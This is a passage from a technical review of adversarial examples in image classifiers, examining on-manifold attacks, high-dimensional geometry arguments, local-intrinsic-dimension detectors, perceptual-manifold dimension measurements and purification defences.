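Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, give a definition based on the true data distribution. Let x be an input with label y, and let p(y | x̃) be the probability that an input x̃ from this distribution has label y. A perturbed version x̃ of x that lies on the manifold is an on-manifold adversarial example if

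f(x̃) ≠ y, but p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other label y′.

The second condition requires the true label to stay the same. Ordinary attacks rely on a small limit on pixel changes to preserve the label. An attack along the manifold needs a separate condition because it can turn a 5 into a 6 through a series of plausible digits.

Nobody knows p for real images, so Stutz and colleagues train a separate generator for each class. An encoder turns x into a short code z, a decoder "dec" turns codes back into images, and the attack looks for a change ζ to the code:

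max over ζ of L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y), subject to ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ 0.3.

A decoder trained only on 7s should draw only images that could be 7s, but 7 may not be the most probable label for every image it draws. Kindermans and Staats (2022) point out in *When adversarial examples are excusable* that some handwritten 7s and 1s are indistinguishable.

The definition therefore depends on how researchers model the manifold. They decide which images belong to it, and their choice of code determines which changes count as small. Moving a letter two pixels sideways may hardly alter the code, but it changes many pixels completely. For photographs, it is unclear even which images belong to the manifold. Kindermans and Staats mention lens distortions and compression artefacts, which one researcher could treat as part of the data and another as a departure from it.

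### Known and learned manifolds

To have one dataset with a known manifold, Stutz and colleagues created FONTS. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, which they shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated at random. For a given letter and typeface, six numbers determine the image, so the manifold consists of six-dimensional pieces in a space of 784 dimensions. They also used EMNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, a set of face photographs, for which they had to learn the class manifolds. They make four claims:

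1. Ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold.
2. On-manifold adversarial examples also exist.
3. On-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary generalisation errors, like mistakes on a test set.
4. Better generalisation does not make a given model less robust to ordinary attacks.

To test the first claim, they attacked networks with an L-infinity limit of 0.3 and measured the L2 distance from each adversarial example to the nearest point on the manifold. On FONTS, this point was almost always the original image, so the distance was about the same as the length of the perturbation. On EMNIST, they replaced the manifold with the flat space spanned by an image's 50 nearest neighbours and got a similar result. They conclude that the attacks leave the manifold almost at right angles.

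As in the circles experiment at high codimension, this is not evidence that attacks favour normal directions, because the normal part of a random perturbation typically has 99.6% of the perturbation's length on FONTS and at least 97% on EMNIST.

Stutz and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect perpendicular attacks. If the loss is the same everywhere on the manifold near x, its slope in every tangent direction is zero, so its gradient must be normal to the manifold. This argument holds best where the network classifies all the nearby data correctly and with high confidence. It fails near an on-manifold error, because the loss must rise along the manifold toward that error.

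On-manifold examples were much harder to find than ordinary ones. The on-manifold examples from FONTS were visibly transformed letters, and on EMNIST one attack removed the tail of an 8. The learned manifolds were imperfect. A generator trained on FONTS drew an irregular "A" that was not strictly on the true manifold, and many of the generated CelebA faces were unrealistic.

To test the third claim, Stutz and colleagues trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. As test error fell, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often. The relationship was clear on FONTS and EMNIST and weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where the generated examples were less like real errors. Adversarial training with on-manifold examples also reduced test error, especially with few training images. On Fashion-MNIST this benefit largely disappeared with the learned manifold, but returned when they used simple shifts, rotations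 and other transformations instead.

An on-manifold adversarial example is an error on a possible input, but low test error does not guarantee on-manifold robustness. Test error measures how often a network misclassifies such inputs, whereas an attack measures the distance from a given input to the nearest error. A network can therefore make few errors and still have one close to an input it classifies correctly.

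More training images barely changed the success rate of ordinary attacks, which supports the fourth claim. An L-infinity limit of 0.3 is so large that a ceiling effect could hide differences between networks, but the average perturbation size on CelebA supported the same conclusion. Adversarial training made the task harder, and on FONTS it needed about 1.5 to 2 times as many images as ordinary training to reach the same accuracy.

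### Concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a task in which errors can be extremely rare and still lie close to almost every input. The inputs are points in 500-dimensional space, spread uniformly over each of two spheres with the same centre. One class is the sphere of radius 1 and the other is the sphere of radius 1.3. Each sphere is a 499-dimensional manifold, so its codimension is only 1. Their attack follows the loss gradient and rescales the point to its original length after each step, so the point stays on its sphere and keeps its true label.

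A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. Yet the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. But 0.18 is more than half the 0.3 gap between the classes, so no classifier could withstand every perturbation of that size if the attacker could leave the manifold.

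Gilmer and colleagues proved that even with a small error rate, a classifier makes errors close to a typical point on the inner sphere. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that the classifier gets wrong, n the number of coordinates, and d the average distance from a random point on the sphere to the nearest error.

1. Of all the sets that cover a share μ of the sphere, a cap around one pole has the largest d. This is a known geometric theorem.
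2. When n is large, the height of a random point along the axis through the poles is roughly normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. The cap therefore begins at a height of about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.
3. Most points are near height zero, so this height is also roughly the average distance to the cap.

Hence, for any classifier, d is at most about

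Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n.

A cap covering 1% of a unit sphere's surface begins at a height of 0.98 above the equator in three dimensions, but at only about 0.10 in 500 dimensions. If a classifier is 99% accurate on the 500-dimensional inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about 0.10, however the errors are arranged. Doubling that distance would require an error rate below two in a million.

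Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks, using three architectures and five training set sizes, and found distances close to this maximum in all of them. Arranging the same amount of error differently would therefore have increased the distances only slightly. For the network with an average distance of 0.18, the maximum would be 0.23 if its error rate were one in 10 million.

One architecture shows how a classifier can be wrong in most directions and still hardly ever make a mistake. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

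a₁z₁² + … + a₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1,

where z is a rotated copy of the input. It is correct everywhere exactly when all the coefficients are between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million random points, yet most of its coefficients were outside this range. A random point spreads its squared length over all 500 axes, so the sum depends mainly on the average coefficient. Only a point that happens to line up with the bad axes reveals the problem. When Gilmer and colleagues trained the same architecture on 50 million points, every coefficient was correct and no adversarial examples remained on the manifold.

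They also checked whether a similar limit could explain adversarial examples on MNIST. They made an artificial set of errors covering 1% of the digits, at one end of the direction of greatest variance, and the average distance from a digit to the nearest error was 6.59. For a real convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average was only 1.3, so the geometry of MNIST doesn't force errors to be nearly as close as they are. When they placed the errors along a direction of low variance instead, a set covering 0.01% of the digits was only 0.084 away on average, as boundary tilting would predict.

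### The objection that the spheres were under-sampled

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell object that Gilmer and colleagues had too few samples to draw conclusions about where adversarial examples lie. They sampled their own manifolds much more densely and emphasise that adversarial examples exist even when a network classifies the whole manifold perfectly.

They are right that the spheres were under-sampled. Placing a training point within 0.18 of every point on a 499-dimensional sphere would take more than 10³⁷⁰ samples. But a learner may not need such dense coverage. The ellipsoid classifier found a perfect solution from 50 million samples because it had only 500 coefficients to learn. The theorem applies to any classifier with a non-zero error rate, however densely the data are sampled, so more data can help only by reducing that rate.

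If the error rate is exactly zero, the theorem sets no limit, and any remaining adversarial examples must be off the manifold. The two positions are therefore compatible. The spheres have 499 intrinsic dimensions and a codimension of 1, while Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's circles have one intrinsic dimension and a codimension of up to 500. If CIFAR-10 has a few dozen intrinsic dimensions out of 3,072, it is much more like the circles.

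### Limits from concentration of measure

The sphere theorem is an example of concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional distributions, almost every point is close to any set with more than a tiny probability. Several papers from 2018 derive limits on robustness from this property. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi) assumes that a smooth generator turns normally distributed codes into data. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi and colleagues) considers data spread over a sphere or a cube, with a cap on the density. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar and colleagues) covers a general class of distributions with this property.

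The normal distribution is the simplest case. Suppose the data have k independent coordinates with a standard deviation of 1, and a classifier errs with probability μ. The share of points within a distance t of an error is then at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + t).

If μ is 1%, this share reaches one half at t = 2.33, whatever the dimension. But the typical distance between two data points is about √(2k), so 2.33 is a small distance only when k is large:

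| Dimension k | 2.33 as a share of the typical distance between points |
|---|---|
| 20 | 37% |
| 43 | 25% |
| 500 | 7% |
| 3,072 | 3% |

To apply such a limit to images, one has to check each of its premises.

*The classifier makes errors.* Real classifiers do, but Gilmer and colleagues note that the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues covers even perfect classifiers. The same mathematics applies to perfect classifiers if one replaces the set of errors with a whole class. When several classes share one concentrated distribution, most points are close to a different class. But a perfect classifier changes its output along the manifold only where the true label changes, so these nearby points are not on-manifold adversarial examples under the definition of Stutz and colleagues.

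The premise that the data are spread out fails in pixel space, because a low-dimensional manifold has no volume there. Adding a little noise does not help. A 30-dimensional manifold thickened by one brightness step either way in each of the other 3,042 directions still fills only about 10⁻⁶⁴⁰⁰ of the cube of possible images, and limits designed for evenly spread data are not useful for sets that small. The premise can hold along the manifold if a smooth generator produces the data, but the limit then depends on how much the generator stretches distances.

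*The dimension is high.* The relevant dimension along the manifold is k, not D. If k is between 20 and 43, the limit would allow the nearest error to a typical input to be at least a quarter as far away as another random input. The limit would be tighter if neighbour-based methods severely underestimate the dimension of images.

FONTS consists of 10,000 separate pieces, one for each combination of letter and typeface, so it violates the assumption that the manifold is in one piece. A classifier could make all its on-manifold errors on 1% of these pieces.

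These theorems therefore don't apply well enough to a manifold with only a few dozen dimensions to make small adversarial perturbations on it unavoidable. The theorems also can't explain why networks are vulnerable off the manifold, since they would apply equally to a classifier that ignored all directions normal to the manifold.

### Curves with computable labels

Kindermans and Staats criticise both earlier experiments for placing the classes on separate manifolds, which leaves the true boundary between classes off the manifold. They therefore created Squiggles, a set of 60 by 60 images of curves, where the task is to tell whether a curve crosses itself. A curve can change smoothly from one class to the other, and a program can compute the correct label at every stage. In the version they analysed most closely, a code of 1,200 numbers generates each curve, but the image depends only on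 100 plotted points, so the manifold has at most 200 dimensions.

They trained a ResNet-34 on 66 million images, then attacked it either by changing the code and recomputing the true label, or by changing the pixels directly.

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 98.75% |
| Most effective on-manifold attack | 94.8% |
| Pixel attack with an L2 norm of 0.15 | 12.86% |
| The same pixel attack after training with noise | 92.84% |

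The on-manifold attack was most effective at an L2 size of 0.075, measured in the code. Larger attacks were less effective because they often moved the curve across the true boundary, where the network's new answer was correct, or made the curve easier to classify. An attacker who chose the best size for each image would fool the network more often, so 94.8% is only an upper limit on on-manifold robust accuracy. The difference from the pixel attack is still very large.

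Kindermans and Staats also estimated each image's distance from the true boundary, again measured in the code. About 53% of ordinary test errors were within 0.01875 of it, compared with 6% of all test images. On-manifold adversarial errors tended to be closer to the boundary than typical images, though not as close as test errors, and many looked ambiguous to people. Pixel attacks worked on images at any distance from the boundary, including curves with an obvious crossing. This is good evidence that the two kinds of attack exploit different weaknesses, at least on this task.

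The last row of the table comes from a network trained on images with random noise added to every pixel. The noise had a typical L2 norm of 4.8, 32 times the size of the attack. Kindermans and Staats describe this as inflating the manifold, so that the attacked images, which were off-manifold for the first network, now lie inside it. The improvement fits the off-manifold explanation, but training with noise would also help under most other explanations, because it teaches a network to ignore small changes in all directions. Most of the effect of the attacks that still succeeded came from the off-manifold part of the perturbation.

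Higher resolution widened the gap between the two kinds of robustness. At 120 by 120 pixels, accuracy under the most effective on-manifold attack was 98.62%, but ordinary training left the network more vulnerable in pixel space. The noise-trained network was 88.52% accurate against a pixel attack with an L2 norm of 0.30, which is equivalent to 0.15 at the lower resolution because the larger images have four times as many pixels.

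### Following the manifold in pixel space

Most on-manifold attacks search a generator's codes. Mahler, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *On-Manifold Projected Gradient Descent*, instead estimate the manifold from the images themselves. They used computer-generated pictures of vehicles that vary in two viewing angles, one around the vehicle and one above the horizon, so each class manifold is a surface. The attack repeats four steps:

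1. Compute the gradient of the network's loss in pixel space.
2. Project it onto the estimated tangent plane.
3. Take a step in that direction.
4. Move the result back to the curved surface and read off its viewing angles.

The tangent part of the gradient was several orders of magnitude smaller than the full gradient, so the attack needed a very large step multiplier. The images have 128 by 128 pixels in three colours, and a random vector in that space would typically have 0.6% of its length in a given plane. Chance alone could therefore explain a reduction of about two orders of magnitude, but "several" suggests that the gradient lies closer to the normal directions than a random vector would.

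Because the attack tracks the viewing angles, a person can interpret the errors it finds in terms of those angles. In one case, it started from a pickup truck seen from 30° above the horizon and found an error at 39°. The network had been trained only on angles from 10° to 30°, so it failed to extrapolate. In another, Mahler and colleagues kept the attack within the training angles. The network misclassified a luxury SUV as a box truck, apparently because of a reflection on its side, which also caused errors on other images. Both cases look like ordinary generalisation errors with identifiable causes, which is consistent with the third claim of Stutz and colleagues, but two cases are too few to show how common such errors are.

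### Do on-manifold perturbations transfer better?

Two networks trained on similar data should largely agree near the manifold, but their behaviour far from it could depend on incidental details of architecture and training. Liu, Guo and Gao (2026) therefore propose in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* that attacks transfer poorly because they drift off the manifold. If so, keeping an attack close to the manifold should help it fool networks other than the one it was built on (the surrogate).

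*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) builds such an attack from the image encoder and decoder of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The attack encodes an image, then changes the code until the decoded picture fools a ResNet-50. It succeeded 89.9% of the time on average across nine networks, including the ResNet-50, compared with 83.4% for the best of seven rival methods. The advantage was larger on four transformer networks, at 86.5% against 72.8%.

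The comparison may be unfair because the attack enforces its L-infinity limit of 16 brightness steps only as a soft penalty. The reported image quality corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 20 steps per pixel value, which a strict limit of 16 would not allow. Encoding and decoding an image without any attack already changes it by about 13 steps.

It is also doubtful that the attacked images stay on the data manifold. The code for a 256 by 256 image has 4,096 numbers, far more than most estimates of the dimension of natural images, so the decoder can probably produce many unnatural pictures. In a study, eight participants judged only 19.0% of the attacked images to be originals, compared with 91.5% of clean images. They judged 57.0% of the images from another diffusion-based attack to be originals, but that attack succeeded in only 51.1% of transfer attempts. Shaar and colleagues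 attribute their attack's success to its smooth, low-frequency changes, an explanation that does not require the images to be on the manifold.

Liu and colleagues kept a strict limit of 0.03. At each step, their method "anchors" the image by passing it through an operation meant to remove off-manifold changes, then uses the result to compute the next step. A second component searches for a better starting point. Together, the two components raised the average success rate over 16 combinations of attacks built on a ResNet-50 from 22.52% to 39.28%. For the basic gradient attack, anchoring alone raised the rate from 15.24% to 20.21%.

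By default, though, the anchor only shrinks the image to 90% of its size and enlarges it back, which blurs it slightly and uses no model of natural images. With both components in use, Liu and colleagues compared anchors for the basic attack. Resizing gave a success rate of 28.59%, a trained denoising network 21.28%, and the two best diffusion models about 33%. If closeness to the manifold were the main cause, the denoising network should have beaten simple resizing.

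Both studies show that smoother perturbations can transfer better, but neither isolates the effect of the manifold. A dataset such as Squiggles would allow a more direct test. Researchers could build tangent and normal perturbations with the same pixel norm and a similar mix of fine and coarse detail, check that the true label has not changed, and compare how often each kind fools a second network.

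## The dimension of the regions a model assigns to each class

A dimension that depends on the network might explain why some networks are more robust than others, which the codimension of the data cannot. Researchers first measured such a dimension around individual adversarial examples, and later for the whole set of inputs that a network assigns to a class.

### Local intrinsic dimension near adversarial examples

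Local intrinsic dimension (LID) is essentially the pointwise dimension of the data at a single point x. Let F(r) be the probability that a random data point lies within a distance r of x. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, define LID as the limit, as r shrinks to zero, of

r·F′(r) / F(r).

On a k-dimensional manifold, this limit is k. They estimate it with the Levina–Bickel method, using the distances from x to its nearest neighbours.

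They expected LID to be higher at adversarial examples, because the neighbours of such a point should come from more than one class manifold. A single flat manifold is enough to produce a rise. If x is at height h above it, the data within distance r of x lie within √(r² − h²) of the point directly below, so F(r) is proportional to (r² − h²)^(k/2) and

r·F′(r) / F(r) = k · r²/(r² − h²).

The estimate is a third higher than k if h is half the distance to the neighbours, but only 1% higher if h is a tenth of that distance. The estimate therefore rises because x is off the manifold, not because x belongs to some higher-dimensional set of adversarial examples.

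Ma and colleagues built a detector on this idea. They estimated an image's LID in every layer of the network, usually from its 20 nearest neighbours among 100 ordinary images, and trained a simple classifier on these estimates. Against the strongest of five attacks on CIFAR-10, the detector had an AUC of 98.9%, compared with 93.8% for a combination of two earlier methods. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random adversarial image higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 50%. LID began to separate the two kinds of image only in the last, fully connected layers. This fits the formula, since an adversarial change is small compared with the distance between photographs but grows as it passes through the network.

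Ma and colleagues tested the detector against an attack that also kept LID low. The attack failed on 95.7% of CIFAR-10 images when the detector used a single layer. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner replied in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that this attack has no limit on the size of its changes, so any failure means the optimiser got stuck. They defeated the detector by making examples that the network misclassified with high confidence, which cut accuracy to 2% with changes of less than four brightness steps per pixel value.

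More training did not make the detector reliable either. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) trained detectors on the same attack and confidence setting they would be tested on, as reported in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*. On CIFAR-10, the detectors caught 89% of examples that barely crossed the decision boundary but only 43% of more confident ones. Training on a mixture of confidence levels kept the detection rate below 45% throughout. On MNIST, one attack built on a different network fooled the target 98% of the time, and the detector caught only 31% of those images. *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) later analysed how perturbations change the measure.

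Ma and colleagues also cite a 2017 theorem by Amsaleg and others, which still concerns the dimension of the data, but in which dimension is a cause of weakness instead of a symptom. As LID and the number of samples tend to infinity, the perturbation needed to change which data points are nearest to x shrinks to zero.

### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore and colleagues moved the question to the network's own regions. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as

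{ x in [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9 },

where p(c | x) is the probability the network gives to c. This is the set of all valid images that the network confidently assigns to the class, including any that look like nothing to a person. To draw a sample from it, they:

1. start from noise, with every pixel value drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1;
2. take a step that raises log p(c | x), following its gradient;
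3. clip pixel values that have left the range from 0 to 1;
4. repeat steps 2 and 3 until p(c | x) exceeds 0.9.

They then compute the participation ratio and the two-neighbour estimate of dimension for up to a million samples, and compare both with the values for real images of the class.

| Network and input size | Ambient dimension | Participation ratio, network's samples | Participation ratio, real images | Two-neighbour estimate, network's samples | Two-neighbour estimate, real images |
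|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,000 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 | about 150 | about 24 |
| CLIP, 32 by 32 pixels | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10–11 | at least 412 | 21–23 |
| CLIP, 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |
| Standard ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | not measured | not measured |

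Salvatore and colleagues call this gap "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They argue that adversarial examples exist because a network's "cat" region fills so much of the space that every picture of a dog is close to it. They conclude that networks cannot become robust until their regions have about as few dimensions as the human concepts.

CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions, so its regions depend on a text prompt. Salvatore and colleagues counted an image as part of a prompt's region if its similarity to the prompt was at least 0.6. The region for the prompt "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg" had about the same measured dimension as the one for "a photo of a bedroom", and all the samples looked like noise. This casts doubt on the claim that the dimension describes a concept, since a meaningless prompt gives about the same value.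 The threshold is also a problem because real photographs typically reach a similarity of only about 0.3 with a simple prompt, so few, if any, photographs of bedrooms are in CLIP's "bedroom" region.

The main evidence comes from 18 CIFAR-10 networks listed on RobustBench. The more robust networks had regions of lower measured dimension, though none had been trained to lower it. The relationship also held for a smaller set of ImageNet networks. For a few classes, samples from the most robust networks began to look like the right object. One network with a robust accuracy of 71% produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, and its participation ratios for those classes were 140, 133 and 80 respectively. The trend was uneven, though, as a network with a robust accuracy of 43% had participation ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, so at least one of its regions measured as large as those of a network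 with no robustness.

### Distance to an ellipsoid

To show why a high dimension would put a region close to every image, Salvatore and colleagues use a toy model. The region is a filled d-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre, and x is a random image. Each coordinate of the difference between x and the centre has a variance of 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6. The ellipsoid does not extend into the other D − d directions, which therefore contribute (D − d)/6 to the expected squared distance. Within the ellipsoid's own d directions, x is about √(d/6) from the centre. If the ellipsoid were a ball of radius R, x would be outside it by √(d/6) − R, or not at all if this is negative. Together,

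expected squared distance ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)².

For an ellipsoid with unequal axes, the paper sets R to the root mean square of the radii. In its simulation, D is 3,072 and the radii are spread evenly between 6 and 30, so R is about 19.3. With d = 20, the formula gives 509, close to the 512 expected for two random points. With d = 3,072, it gives (22.6 − 19.3)² ≈ 11, but the paper reports about 50.

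The reported figure is correct, and the error comes from approximating the ellipsoid as a ball. Solving for the nearest point on the full-dimensional ellipsoid gives a squared distance of about 52. A random image lies outside the ellipsoid mainly along the ellipsoid's short axes, which the ball approximation averages with the long ones.

Either way, an attacker can't reach the toy region. A perturbation at the usual L-infinity limit has a squared length of at most 3, and the squared distance to the region is 52. Taking square roots, the region is about four times as far away as the perturbation can reach. The model shows that adding dimensions brings a region much closer, but not that it brings the region close enough for an attack.

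Dimension alone does not determine distance. Suppose the region is a ball of radius 1 in all 3,072 dimensions. Its participation ratio is 3,072, the highest possible, yet its expected squared distance from a random image is (22.6 − 1)² ≈ 468, almost as far as a single point would be. The ball also has almost no volume compared with the cube of possible images. To be near everything, a region must be wide as well as high-dimensional, and shrinking a region evenly in all directions does not change its participation ratio.

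### All such regions have full dimension

The probability p(c | x) is a continuous function of x. If it is 0.95 at some image, it stays above 0.9 for every valid image close enough to that one. The region therefore contains a small D-dimensional piece around each of its points, so its true dimension is D. This holds for any network and any class, provided the region is not empty.

Even a perfectly robust network would assign each class a full-dimensional region, because it has to give one label to the entire tube that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell define around each class manifold. Robustness therefore cannot require regions that are strictly 20-dimensional. Human concepts also cover full-dimensional regions, since a photograph of a cat with slight noise in all 3,072 coordinates is still a photograph of a cat.

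Salvatore and colleagues therefore measured how their samples spread out, and their comparison with real images is between two ways of sampling. A standard network confidently classifies most CIFAR-10 photographs of cats as cats, so these photographs are also in its "cat" region. The region's participation ratio would be about 10 if measured on these photographs, but it is about 3,000 when measured on altered noise. Neither figure is the dimension of the region, and the human concept was never measured using altered noise.

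### The effect of starting from noise

A small change to a noise image is enough to make an ordinarily trained network classify it as a cat. The sampler stops as soon as the probability passes 0.9, so the final image is nearly the same as the starting one. Uniform noise has a total variance of 3,072/12 = 256, and samples changed only by the size of an adversarial perturbation keep almost all of that variance.

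The participation ratio of untouched noise is easy to work out. With N samples it is about

D / (1 + D/N),

because a finite sample makes the variances look slightly unequal. For a million samples this is 3,063 at the size of CIFAR-10 images and about 130,800 at the size of the ImageNet ones. Both are close to the values in the table for standard networks. Other measurements by Salvatore and colleagues agree with this explanation. The variances of a standard network's samples cluster tightly around 0.1 in every direction, and the variance of uniform noise is 0.083. The samples also have equal power at all spatial frequencies, like white noise, whereas in natural images power falls with roughly the square of the frequency.

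Different starting images would give a different dimension estimate for the same region. If every run began from the same grey image, the basic sampler would return the same result each time, and the measured dimension would be zero. If each run began from an image of a single uniform colour, with the colour varying between runs, three numbers would determine the outcome, so the samples would have at most about three intrinsic dimensions. Starting from noise is a reasonable way to explore the space widely, but the estimates then depend on the noise and the sampler as well as the network.

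For robust networks the sampler has to travel further, which can lower the participation ratio without making the region smaller. Suppose the samples keep all of the original noise and also vary along ten shared directions, with an extra variance of 6 in each. The participation ratio becomes

(256 + 60)² / (3,062 × (1/12)² + 10 × (6 + 1/12)²) ≈ 255,

about the figure for the most robust networks. These samples are more spread out than the noise and still fill all 3,072 dimensions. The real samples are more complicated, but their variances have a similar pattern in one respect. They become less equal as robustness rises, yet even the most robust networks lack the long tail of almost vanishing variances that natural images have.

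Salvatore and colleagues also measured the angles between the directions in which the samples vary most and those in which natural images vary most. The two sets overlapped barely more than expected by chance, even for the most robust networks. Samples can thus have a low participation ratio while varying mostly in directions unlike those of natural images.

The confidence threshold and changes to the sampler also make networks harder to compare. Robust networks tend to be less confident. Salvatore and colleagues report that those trained on ImageNet give correctly classified images a probability of only 60–70%, while standard networks often exceed 85%. Their ImageNet threshold was 0.8, so only for the robust networks did the sampler have to find inputs that the network assigned a higher probability than it gives typical photographs. They also had to add noise or momentum to the sampler for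 some networks, mostly the robust ones. The sampler never reached the threshold for two combinations of network and class, including the "horse" class of the most robust network.

### Correlation and cause

The hypothesis also predicts that random images are further from lower-dimensional regions. Salvatore and colleagues measured how far the sampler moved from its starting noise and found this pattern. The squared distance was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional regions and close to zero for the highest-dimensional ones. These figures are upper limits on the true distance to each region, because gradient ascent may not find the region's nearest point. The distances from natural images of other classes were slightly smaller and closely tracked those from noise.

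These distances are useful, but they hardly test the role of dimension. The distance from a dog photograph to the "cat" region is the size of an attack that makes the model confidently classify the dog as a cat, and robust accuracy depends on the size of the smallest successful attack. Distance and robust accuracy should therefore be correlated under any theory of adversarial examples. Distance should also be correlated with measured dimension, since samples that have hardly moved must look like noise.

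Robustness could also be the cause of the low measured dimension rather than its result. Adversarial training teaches a network to change its output slowly as the input changes. The sampler then needs a longer path to reach 0.9 and adds patterns that the samples share, which lowers their participation ratio. Comparing 18 trained networks cannot show which causes the other, and the networks also differ in architecture, training data and training method.

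An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by training a network with a penalty on the participation ratio of its samples, without showing it adversarial examples, and then attacking it. If Salvatore and colleagues are right, the network should become more robust. If the low dimension is a by-product, the network could satisfy the penalty by adding a few large shared patterns to its samples while its decision boundary stayed close to real images. Repeating the original measurements from several kinds of starting image would be easier and would show whether the ranking of networks depends on that choice.

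### An earlier measurement with the opposite sign

Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, had already measured the same kind of region in another way. They take a random flat d-dimensional slice of the input space through a training image of some other class, and search it for an input that the network assigns to the target class with a probability of at least 50%. In a D-dimensional input space, two flat spaces generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least D, so if d is just large enough for the search to succeed, the region's effective dimension is D − d. For a CIFAR-10 network with over 90% accuracy, every class had an effective dimension above 3,000 out of a possible 3,072, so slices of fewer than 72 dimensions were enough.

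For a region that is not flat, effective dimension measures how much of the view from the starting image the region takes up. This can differ greatly from the participation ratio. For example, a ball of radius 1 at a typical distance of 22.6 has an effective dimension of about 3,072/22.6² ≈ 6, but a participation ratio of 3,072. Effective dimension is better suited to the argument about adversarial examples because it depends on the region's size and distance.

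By this measure, better-performing networks generally had higher-dimensional regions. The dimension rose with the width of the network and the size of the training set, and it was lower for networks trained on random labels. Networks with higher-dimensional regions were also more robust to random noise and to 15 kinds of image corruption. Averaging the outputs of several networks was the exception, improving performance but lowering the dimension.

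Fort and Ganguli co-wrote both papers, but the later one does not cite the earlier. The results do not contradict each other outright, because resistance to random noise differs from resistance to attacks and the papers study different networks. Still, if a high dimension were harmful in itself, it would be odd for it to accompany better performance on clean, noisy and corrupted images. Applying the slicing method to the 18 RobustBench networks would show whether the disagreement comes from the measure or from the type of robustness.

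### Geometry measured from real images

A measurement that starts from real images avoids the problem with noise. Paiton and colleagues compared the boundary around CIFAR-10 test images before and after adversarial training. Adversarial training moved the boundary outwards and made it flatter, and mattered more than the architecture or the accuracy on clean images. Changes that reached the boundary became visible to a person at about the twentieth perpendicular direction in the robust network, and only beyond the fiftieth in the ordinary one. Adversarial training also usually increased the number of classes found near an image. These results describe robustness in terms of distance and curvature and do not require the class regions to lose dimensions.

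Geometry can also be misleading when networks are tested with different attacks. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 48 small MNIST networks, 45 of them with one of three kinds of attack, and measured how far attacks moved the activations in the last hidden layer. The defence that lost the least accuracy under its own attack had the largest movements, and the two measures ranked the defences in opposite orders. But that defence's own attack was weak. It lowered an undefended network's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, while another attack of the same nominal size lowered it by 23.2. Ismalej and colleagues also used the stronger attack, at its largest size, on that defence, the defence trained against the stronger attack, and the undefended networks. Accuracy and movement ranked these three groups in the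 same order.

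## Defences that move inputs back to the data manifold

If adversarial examples fool a network by leaving the data manifold, it should help to move every input back before classifying it. Researchers call this purification. It needs no adversarial examples for training and leaves the classifier as it is. The argument for it has four premises:

1. Adversarial examples lie off the data manifold.
2. A generative model trained on clean images captures the manifold.
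3. Projection, which replaces an input with the nearest point on the manifold, returns an image close to the original.
4. The classifier is right on the manifold.

### How the premises can fail

Some adversarial examples lie on the manifold, so projection leaves them unchanged. Moving an input off the manifold is also not enough to cause an error. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) found in *PixelDefend* that random noise and attacks both make images improbable under a model of the training data, but noise reduces accuracy much less.

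Projecting inputs onto the manifold learned by a generative model damages clean images if the model fails to cover them. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder of Shamir and colleagues, for instance, reconstructed clean images with errors larger than a typical adversarial perturbation. If the model also covers unrealistic images, an attacked image may already lie on the learned manifold, and projection would then leave it unchanged.

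Projection has a unique answer only within the manifold's reach τ. Suppose an attack moves a clean image x by a distance ε. The nearest point on the manifold is at most ε from the attacked image, because x itself is that close, so it is at most 2ε from x. Projection can therefore leave the image farther from the original than the attack did. For ε below τ, a theorem of Federer's gives another limit,

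ετ / (τ − ε),

which is 1.11ε if ε is a tenth of the reach. On a flat manifold, projection removes the normal part of the perturbation and keeps the whole tangent part.

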